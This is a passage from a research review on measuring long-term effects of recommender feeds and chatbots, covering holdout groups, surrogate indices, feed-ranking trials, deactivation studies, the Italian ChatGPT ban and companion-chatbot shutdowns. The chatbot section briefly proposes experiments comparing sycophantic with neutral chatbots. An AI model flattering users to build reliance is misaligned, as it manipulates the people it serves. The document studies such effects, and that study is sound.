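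A company that already has a holdout group could learn more at little cost by sending both groups a questionnaire. With 10,000 answers from each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in, say, sleep quality or life satisfaction. It would also need to contact people who had cancelled their subscriptions.

Holdout groups require engineers to maintain an old version that few people use, and users in the group miss out on improvements. Since the changes arrive together, the company also can't tell which of them caused the difference. Even a long comparison mixes how people react to what is on the screen today with how months of use have changed them.

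### Isolating what users have learned

Google's search advertising team needed to separate the immediate effect of showing more ads from gradual changes in people's habits. Showing more ads earns the company more at once, but people may gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why simply running an A/B test for months did not work. The immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and this variation can hide a small change in habits.

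Their solution was to give both groups the same treatment afterwards:

1. Before the test, both groups see the same ads, so the team can check that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group sees the usual ads (A) and the other sees more of them (B).
3. Both groups then see the same ads again. Because nothing on their screens differs any longer, any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what they experienced in the previous months.

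This design gives no answer until the test is over. To follow the learning as it happens, the team added a further group, made up of different people each day, who saw B for that day only. The researchers compared them with people who had been seeing B for months. Suppose that the newcomers click on 3.0% of the ads and the long-exposed group clicks on 2.7%. Both are looking at the same kind of page, so exposure has reduced people's willingness to click by a tenth. If B contains 10% more ads, its long-run effect on the number of clicks is:

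1.10 × (2.7 / 3.0) = 0.99

In this invented example, an apparent gain of 10% has become a loss of 1%. Google found strong learning effects on smartphones. It cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They also found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before, so good ads could make people more attentive.

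One weakness of the method is that Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in a browser, so anyone who deleted theirs dropped out of the long-exposed group, which could bias the results. The team checked for this bias in several ways and considered it unlikely to explain the results. The test periods, usually about three months, may also have been too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which the effects of advertising after a year could be more than twice those after two months.

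### The surrogate index

Long tests are too slow for most decisions, so companies also try to predict long-term effects from early signals. Medical researchers have done this for decades, for example by using tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several such signals.

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from a short experiment that records people's early results but ends before the long-term outcome is known. The other is a historical record of people whose early results and long-term outcomes are both known. Let S be the early results, X a person's characteristics at the start and Y the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome among people in the historical record with the same early results and characteristics:

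index(S, X) = average of Y, given S and X

estimated long-term effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Imagine that a company is testing a new feed and wants to know how it will affect the number of days on which people use the app over the next six months. It has two early signals from a two-week test. In its historical records, each extra active day in the first two weeks went with 5 more active days later, and each post that a user chose to hide went with 3 fewer. In the test, the new feed raises early active days by 0.20 per person and hidden posts by 0.10. The estimate is:

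5 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.7 extra days

This is correct only under three assumptions. The treatment and control groups must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The early signals must capture every way the feed affects the outcome, a condition known as surrogacy. The relationship between the signals and the outcome must be the same in the historical record as in the experiment.

Surrogacy would fail if the new feed slowly reduced people's trust in what they read without at first affecting their visits or the number of posts they hid. If that loss of trust later led to 2 fewer active days per person, the true effect would be −1.3 days.

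Confounding can do as much damage. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and also more in six months, so the figure of 5 partly reflects their free time. Suppose that an extra day caused by the feed leads to only 1 more day later. The estimate then changes sign:

1 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.1 days

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a change can increase early engagement but reduce the number of people who stay. In the Pandora experiment, estimates based on ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical controls.

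The company's own actions can make the last assumption fail. A participant in the workshop described a case in which activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could exploit this by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before. This is Goodhart's law again, and companies therefore have reason to keep checking an index after they start using it.

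The method can work well when researchers have good historical data. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California with nine years of outcome data. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from people's first 18 months there and the long-term records of three other sites. The estimate for employment was close to the real effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of direct measurement. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that the standard error reflects only random variation, not hidden confounding, so a precise index can still be wrong.

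Netflix has run the largest published check on a recommender. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict results after 63 days. Their index, which used only early values of the outcome itself, led to the same statistical conclusion as the full test about 95% of the time, and no change it supported was found harmful in the full test.

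That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the full tests found no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22% of what the index was predicting. The index identified 65% of the changes that the full tests supported. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because a company that tests for two weeks can run many more tests and make up for the changes it misses. The argument is reasonable for a company looking for improvements but weaker for one trying to rule out harm, because missing a third of harmful changes would be a serious failure.

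Choosing the early signals is also difficult. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Pinterest looked for behaviour that predicted when occasional users would become regular ones. Clicking on more images seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one once they adjusted for how many images each person had seen. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth remained good signs. Pinterest now rewards its recommender for such behaviour and reports that more people return. The researchers call following one image to the next a "rabbit hole". It may reflect real interest, but return visits alone aren't enough to tell interest from a habit that the user regrets.

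### A campaign that taught the recommender

All these methods become harder to apply when the recommender learns from the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform tried to reduce late-night use by asking 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the recommender gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

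The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the campaign week, 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. Yet the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Its total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and its night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues believe the campaign corrected a mistake by the recommender, which had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When they responded to the reminders, the recommender updated its estimate of their tastes and changed what it showed them. The content of people's feeds supports this explanation: over the following eight weeks, subjects popular with fans of celebrity videos, such as games and anime, took up a larger share of the feed, while books and cars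 took up less. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% of its previous level after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games. Perhaps people got used to staying up late, and the recommender showed them what people tend to watch at night. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the campaign affected only those who received a reminder because of it, their night-time use must have almost doubled in that week, after a single boosted video of under 30 seconds. To separate the effect of habit from that of the recommender's learning, the platform could repeat the campaign and stop the recommender from using the resulting data for a random half of the people who receive reminders.

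Whatever the explanation, the campaign did the opposite of what the platform said it intended. It would have looked like a success if the platform had only counted how many people watched the reminders. A company that adds a wellbeing feature therefore has to measure the behaviour it hopes to change, and keep measuring it after the feature is removed.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

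Academic researchers usually ask broader questions than companies do, such as whether ranking by algorithm changes people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this with Meta's cooperation by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on both platforms and showed them more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them fewer uncivil posts. The trial detected no effect on their political attitudes, and its sample was large enough to make any average effect above roughly 0.03 standard deviations unlikely.

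The dispute concerns the control group's algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that the original paper did not report them. The control group's algorithm therefore changed during the trial and was unusually strict about untrustworthy news for part of it.

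Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the changes. The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes might matter. Set the share in the chronological feed at 100, so that the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1. If the changes reduced the latter by 24% throughout the trial, the usual algorithm would have produced:

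59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8

The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41% to 22%, or to about 32% if the changes applied only from election day, 3 November. In either case, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues caution that the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently, and that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

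Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their trial remains a fair comparison of two feeds during those three months. It is weaker evidence of how Facebook's algorithm ordinarily affects users, including their political attitudes, because the control group may have seen less misinformation than usual.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Meta has never published the full list of changes with their dates. According to Tech Policy Press, a leaked memo from a congressional investigation describes 12 of the 63 changes. Academics commonly register their plans before a trial, but the company whose product they are studying doesn't have to. The company could at least keep a dated log of changes to the feed and give it to the researchers when the trial ends.

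### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial could measure only what happens when people stop using an algorithm they have used for years. If the algorithm had its effect early and the effect lasts, switching it off will change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never had one.

The 2023 trial on X could test this because Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. They didn't need the company's help because the site already let users choose their feed. The trial included 4,965 active users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

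Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. It also led them to follow conservative activists, which helps to explain why switching it off had little effect.

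The trial found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party loyalty may take far longer than a few weeks to shift. The algorithm may instead change which issues people think about without changing their deeper commitments. A follow-up survey a year later would help distinguish between these possibilities.

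The results offer a plausible explanation for the null result at Meta, but they don't prove it. The two trials took place on different platforms, three years apart, and X's algorithm may have had a stronger political slant. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the trial may also have been unusual. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it, and few such people exist.

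### Reranking a feed from outside

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, including how long people stay, whose posts they see and how much of the content is political. If their attitudes change, it is hard to say why. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tried a more precise method, using a browser extension to reorder the posts in people's existing X feeds as each page loaded. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary on the work, explains that the extension did this with a language model and without the platform's cooperation.

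The model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) counts this among the clearest causal evidence so far that social media algorithms affect polarisation.

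The study is strong evidence about the effect of one part of the feed, because the rest stayed largely the same. It doesn't show whether the change in feeling would last or grow over months. The method also works only in a web browser, while many people read X in a phone app. Still, it lets outsiders test a feed that the company has not built. Researchers could use it to test whether people sleep better when their feed contains fewer gripping videos late at night.

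### What trials on individuals miss

All of these trials randomise the people who read posts and leave conditions unchanged for the people who write them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss the algorithm's effect on what people write. Ranking by engagement rewards some messages, so people who want an audience learn to write more of them. Over time this changes the posts available to everyone, including people who never use the algorithmic feed.

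Suppose that 20% of political posts would be hostile in a world without engagement ranking. With ranking, hostile posts attract more attention, and writers respond until 30% of posts are hostile. The algorithm then favours these posts, so they make up 36% of what people see in the algorithmic feed. A trial would compare these feeds:

| Feed | Share of hostile posts |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic feed | 36% |
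| Chronological feed, in the trial | 30% |
| Chronological feed, if no platform ranked by engagement | 20% |

The trial would find a difference of 6 percentage points, although ranking has increased exposure to hostile posts by 16 percentage points. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise, but no closer to 16. The effect that a trial misses could also be a benefit. If a company reduced the reach of clickbait for everybody, publishers might stop producing it, and the benefit would be larger than a trial on a few thousand readers had suggested.

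Null results in individual trials are therefore compatible with a large effect on public debate, but this argument does not establish that such an effect exists or how large it is. Trials on individual readers cannot measure it. Researchers could instead randomise the writers, for example by giving some of them less reach for hostile posts and seeing whether they change what they write. A company could also introduce a new ranking system in randomly chosen countries or online communities and compare each as a whole with those that kept the old system. This second design would have far fewer units to compare, perhaps 30 countries instead of 30,000 people, and posts would still cross borders.

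### From feeds to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot companies may face the same problem as recommender companies when they change a model or its standing instructions. Random assignment and holdout groups work equally well for chatbots and recommenders. OpenAI could, for instance, keep a small random group of users on one version of ChatGPT for six months and ask them the same questions as everyone else. But chatbots differ from feeds in ways that affect how researchers should design experiments.

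| | Feed | Chatbot | Consequence for an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Posts that already exist | A new reply for each request | Researchers can't rearrange a fixed set of items, and have to change the model or its instructions |
| Audience | Many people see the same post | Usually one person sees the reply | Researchers can't follow one item's effects across many users |
| What persists | Accounts followed, and tastes inferred from behaviour | Memory of what the user has said | A user who returns to the old version may bring the effects along |
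| User's part | Can scroll without choosing a subject | Has to write something | The user's requests change along with the replies |

Because a chatbot has no chronological feed, researchers have to decide what to compare it with. A neutral chatbot, an older model, a search engine and no chatbot at all are all reasonable choices, and each comparison measures a different effect.

Google's design for isolating learned behaviour would be especially useful. Researchers could assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for three months and then give everyone the neutral one. Any remaining difference in how much people relied on it would come from the earlier months. But some of that difference might lie in the chatbot's memory, which could contain three months of notes about a user who expects praise. Clearing the memory for a random half of each group would separate the two. Suppose that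 people then rated their reliance on a seven-point scale as follows:

| | Previously sycophantic | Previously neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Memory cleared | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, 0.2 points of the difference remain in the users, and the other 0.4 depend on what the system has stored. The company could remove the 0.4 by clearing or rewriting the memory, but not the 0.2. Some people would be upset to find that a chatbot had forgotten them, so researchers would need to warn participants in advance and wait for that reaction to pass before measuring reliance.

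The surrogate index is further from practical use. Recommender companies can check their predictions because return visits appear in the logs a few weeks or months later. Loneliness and unaided skill don't appear in logs, so a chatbot company would first have to measure them in long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that estimating an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has signals. An index based on five early signs of dependence would therefore need at least five suitable long trials, and preferably many more.

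Outsiders can study chatbots without a company's cooperation, and in one respect more easily than feeds. They can build their own chatbot on a commercial or openly available model and assign people to different versions, as many of the chatbot trials did. They can't easily reproduce the months of memories and habits that someone has built up with ChatGPT. A browser extension could avoid this problem by rewriting ChatGPT's own replies as they arrive, for example to remove flattery. Unlike reranking a feed, this would change the course of the conversation, because the user would respond to the altered reply and the model would respond to the user. The trial would measure the effect of the whole altered conversation, which is closer to what a company would want to know before changing its model.

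Chatbot users affect one another less directly than the readers and writers of a feed, since people don't usually write to ChatGPT to reach a large audience. But a company may train its next model on users' ratings, so one group's preference for flattery could change the replies everyone receives. A trial that assigns individuals to existing chatbots would miss this effect, just as trials of feeds miss changes in what people post.

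## Experiments that take the system away

To measure how a chatbot affects new users, researchers need people who have never used one, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming harder to find. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay existing users to stop. Researchers have run such experiments on social media for about a decade, and Zhao and colleagues ran one on AI assistants in 2026.

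### How the design works

A typical deactivation experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers recruit regular users of a product and keep those who would give it up for a stated payment.
2. They randomly assign some people to a long break and the rest to a short one.
3. They check who stays away, using the provider's records or software that blocks access.
4. They compare everyone by assigned group, including people who broke the rules.

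The control group takes a short break so that everyone believes they are in a study about stopping. This makes the groups more alike in what they expect and in how likely they are to drop out. But the trial then measures only the effect of the extra days or weeks without the system. If most of the benefit came on the first day and lasted, both groups would get it and the trial would not detect it.

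The payment also determines who takes part. Someone who needs the product for work, or feels unable to cope without it, will probably refuse a modest sum. The results therefore may not apply to the most dependent users.

### Quitting Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,844 US Facebook users how much money they would want for giving up the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, then paid a random subset to do so. The paid group reported higher wellbeing than the control group and spent more time socialising with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone. Their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news, which a trial measuring only wellbeing would have missed.

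People continued to use Facebook much less after the break. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, they also wanted 14% less money to give it up. Economists often use such amounts to estimate how much a product benefits its users. The drop suggests that current users may overestimate how much they would miss Facebook.

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025; journal version 2026). They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off it for one week. They then asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

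Some people went back early. On a typical day after the first week, 15% to 20% of the long-break group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, the researchers in effect divided the difference between the assigned groups by the share of use that the offer had removed. For Facebook, their results imply:

effect of staying away = 0.052 / 0.87 = 0.060 standard deviations

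This calculation assumes the offer affected people's feelings only by keeping them off Facebook. Its result would be slightly too high if the extra $125 also cheered them up.

The estimate for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. Both effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven earlier trials of giving up social media had a weighted average effect of 0.11, and the highest estimate, 0.47, came from a trial with only 140 people. Larger trials of chatbots may likewise find smaller effects than the early, small ones.

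Some people may also be affected more than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, giving up Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs testing in a new trial.

Records from participants' phones show that people who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but only 9 fewer minutes a day on apps overall. Those who gave up Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

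Allcott and colleagues also used the 2020 data to test the methods researchers use when they cannot run an experiment. They compared heavy users with light users, and the same people at different times, as panel surveys do. Both methods gave estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a good reason for caution about the panel surveys of chatbot users.

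Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 trial, and fewer than 1% of them completed it. Of those invited, 43,249 agreed to deactivate and completed the enrolment survey. The researchers weighted their results to allow for the low participation, but weighting can correct only part of the problem. Meta's own researchers worked on the study, but the company could not block publication. This safeguard is important because Meta left another deactivation study unpublished.

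### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and accept $40 a week for stopping. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, including any on their phones.

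Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent reason, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tested whether a tool people use for recipes, shopping and work can affect their social lives.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
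|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Number of social interactions a day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

The gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew significantly over the two weeks, although the average difference was not significant. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly either. A trial of 625 people could easily miss an effect as small as 0.06, so this result does not show that a break from AI improves mood less than a break from Facebook.

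One explanation is that people who cannot ask a chatbot ask other people instead. In written answers, 7.7% of the long-break group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and another 42% noticed little or no change.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialised more, or more happily, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits the explanation, but they did not randomise how much people socialised, and feeling less lonely may make people more sociable. Diaries could provide more detail. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean knowledge workers went without chatbots for four working days and filled in an online diary when they felt the urge to use one. A larger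 study could use such diaries to see whether people asked a colleague, searched the web or gave up on the task.

Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the effect did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day. Perhaps people take months to get out of the habit of asking others for help. But early users may also differ from later ones in age, occupation or social life, and the researchers could not randomise when people had opened their accounts. If the result for length of use holds up, trials that give a chatbot to new users for a month will underestimate its effects.

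Two weeks after the break ended, the long-break group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break.

### How far to trust the loneliness result

The trial's main estimate is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, which includes both worthwhile and negligible effects. Zhao and colleagues had chosen a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times as large as the one they found. They measured each person up to five times, which made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have.

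Even so, a trial of this size tends to exaggerate the small effects it detects. If the true effect were 0.05, only about one such trial in five would show a significant reduction, and the estimates in those trials would average about 0.11, close to the published figure. The researchers had specified loneliness in advance as a separate hypothesis, so they did not correct the loneliness result for the other main outcomes. That result would not have passed a standard correction for three outcomes, although the later follow-up result did pass one.

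Attrition is a more serious concern. About 86% of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The long-break group could earn an $80 bonus, while the control group could earn only $5.71. If control participants with busy social lives were the most likely to stop answering, those who remained would be lonelier than the full control group, and the long break would look more helpful than it was.

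A rough calculation shows how large this bias would have to be. If the control group had answered at the same rate as the long-break group, about 14% of its respondents would have been people who in fact dropped out. For their absence to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have fallen by much more than that of the other controls:

0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

A gap that large is unlikely, but a gap of only about 0.08 would make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that draws on each person's earlier answers, and as a check they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts. The results were similar in size and direction. Neither method can correct for something that nobody recorded, such as a new relationship that left someone too busy for surveys.

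Participants also knew how long their break was. Someone who has gone without ChatGPT for two weeks may want to believe it was worthwhile, or may guess what the researchers hope to find. Giving everyone at least a one-day break only partly solves this problem. Mood did not change, which is mildly reassuring, because people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling happier too. But they might have expected the researchers to care most about the questions on their social lives.

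Another reason for doubt is that, at the follow-up, the long-break group reported using AI much less than the control group, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Only 326 people shared these records, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Alternatively, people may have overstated how much they had cut down, in which case they might also have understated their loneliness. If their use did return to normal, the lasting fall in loneliness would have to come from something else, such as friendships they had revived during the break.

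Among participants who finished, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the control group followed the rules and stayed away completely. The violations probably make the estimate slightly too low. If the rule-breakers gained nothing, the effect on everyone else would be about 0.12, but many rule-breakers may have sent only a message or two. OpenAI helped fund participants' payments but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

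The trial is reasonable evidence that a break from AI assistants can slightly reduce loneliness, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is or how long it lasts. A repeat with about 1,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, and about 4,000 people would be needed for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Paying both groups the same amount for completing the surveys, with a large share paid at the end, might reduce the difference in dropout between them.

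### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Sometimes a government or a technical fault removes a system from everyone at once, including people who would never have joined a paid trial. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Two groups of researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

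A simple comparison of Italy before and after the ban would assume that nothing else changed. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in countries without a ban:

effect = change in Italy − change in the other countries

For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day fell from 24% to 21% in Italy and from 23% to 22% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that without the ban, Italy would have followed the same trend as the other countries. An Italian holiday or a large local project could make that assumption false.

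Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, checked that activity had not already been diverging before the ban. They also repeated the analysis with false ban dates, including the week before Easter 2022, and found no comparable pattern. Yet their results differ from those in *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
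|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Effect of losing ChatGPT on output | No significant overall effect | 6.4% lower |
| Less experienced programmers | More output | The largest losses |

Both findings could be correct. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, so beginners may have worked faster for a few days without it, then fallen behind once they reached problems they couldn't solve alone. But the researchers also measured output differently and chose different countries, and their results may depend on these choices. Kreitmeir and Raschky themselves had reported a sizable but brief fall in output in an earlier version of their work, *The Unintended Consequences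 of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023).

The ban was also incomplete. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy within days, and programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot. Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds are unlikely to have affected their results much. They also report that programmers acquired 8.4% fewer skills during the ban, but they measured skills by counting the new programming languages people used. Someone can use a new language with ChatGPT's help without learning much of it.

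Technical outages offer many shorter tests. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compares small investors' trades in each share during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trades at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Because outages come without warning, researchers can use them to study how people act when they suddenly lose access to AI, but outages end too soon to show changes in loneliness or skill.

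### When a companion changes or disappears

The removals that have caused the most distress involved chatbots people were attached to. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums from the 30 days before and after two updates (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the colder GPT-5.

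| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The timing and content of these posts make it very likely that the updates upset people. The percentages do not show how many users were upset, because an update also changes who posts. A forum might have 1,000 posts a month, of which 130 are negative. If 403 more people each posted one complaint and everyone else posted as before, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38%. Those complaints would be sincere but might come from a tiny fraction of the app's users. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are more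 likely to be heavy users and that the posts are not clinical assessments.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option after the protests, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that people wrote about it much as they might about a friend who had died. A trial offering $40 a week would be unlikely to recruit the woman described in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to reduce her use from 15 hours a day to eight.

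Following the same accounts over time avoids some of the problems of counting posts but creates others. In July 2026 the Chinese AI service Doubao gave 11 days' notice that it would shut down the chatbots its users had created. For *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 posts about the shutdown from the social network Weibo. Accounts that wrote more about companionship or farewell before the shutdown later wrote more about saving conversations and recreating the chatbot's persona. But only 114 of the 692 accounts that posted after the announcement posted again after the shutdown. Those that stopped posting had, on average, used the language of companionship more often, so the study may have lost many of the most attached users. It also had no normal period for comparison, because almost nobody had discussed the chatbots in such terms before the announcement.

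Researchers can survey former users about what they did next. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its mental health chatbot, from the UK in January 2026 because of regulatory uncertainty. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) asked former users where they had mainly turned for support since then. About 27% named general AI tools such as ChatGPT, 26% had sought no support, 8% named a private therapist and 5% named the National Health Service. About 60% said their access to support had worsened.

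Only 5.3% of those invited responded, and they had typically used Ash for ten sessions, compared with two for non-respondents. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, which has an interest in showing that people miss its product. The survey had no control group and no measure of how people felt before the withdrawal, so it cannot show whether losing Ash made anyone worse off.

The effects of removing an AI system may differ depending on whether users can switch to another one. Zhao and colleagues blocked all the main AI assistants, so their participants could not easily switch, whereas many Ash users did. The effect of losing a chatbot also depends on whether someone has friends to ask instead.

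Grief after a shutdown doesn't show whether the chatbot had been good or bad for people. Someone may mourn a companion that helped them through a divorce, or one that had gradually replaced their friends. To find out, researchers would need to know how people were doing before the shutdown and follow them until the initial distress had passed.

Companies could test how losing a model affects its users when they next retire one. They could withdraw it from a randomly chosen half of users three months before withdrawing it from the rest, and ask both groups about loneliness, mood and sleep throughout. Everyone would lose the model eventually, so the trial would change only the date. It would also include people who would never accept payment to stop using the model. Companies would need to warn users well in advance, offer help to those in distress and be ready to restore access if people came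 to harm.

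## Tests of what users can do with and without AI

Someone who has worked with an AI assistant for a year may do their job faster with it but worse without it, so researchers have to measure assisted and unaided performance separately. An employer or a patient may care mainly about the quality of the assisted work, but people still need unaided skill to work when the system is unavailable and to notice its mistakes when it is running.

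### Two effects and four combinations

A trial that separates the two outcomes has four steps:

1. Researchers test everyone without AI.
2. They randomly assign some people to practise or work with AI and the rest to do the same without it.
3. They score this work, which shows how AI affects assisted performance.
4. They take the AI away and give everyone the same new test, ideally days or weeks later. This shows how having had AI affects unaided skill.

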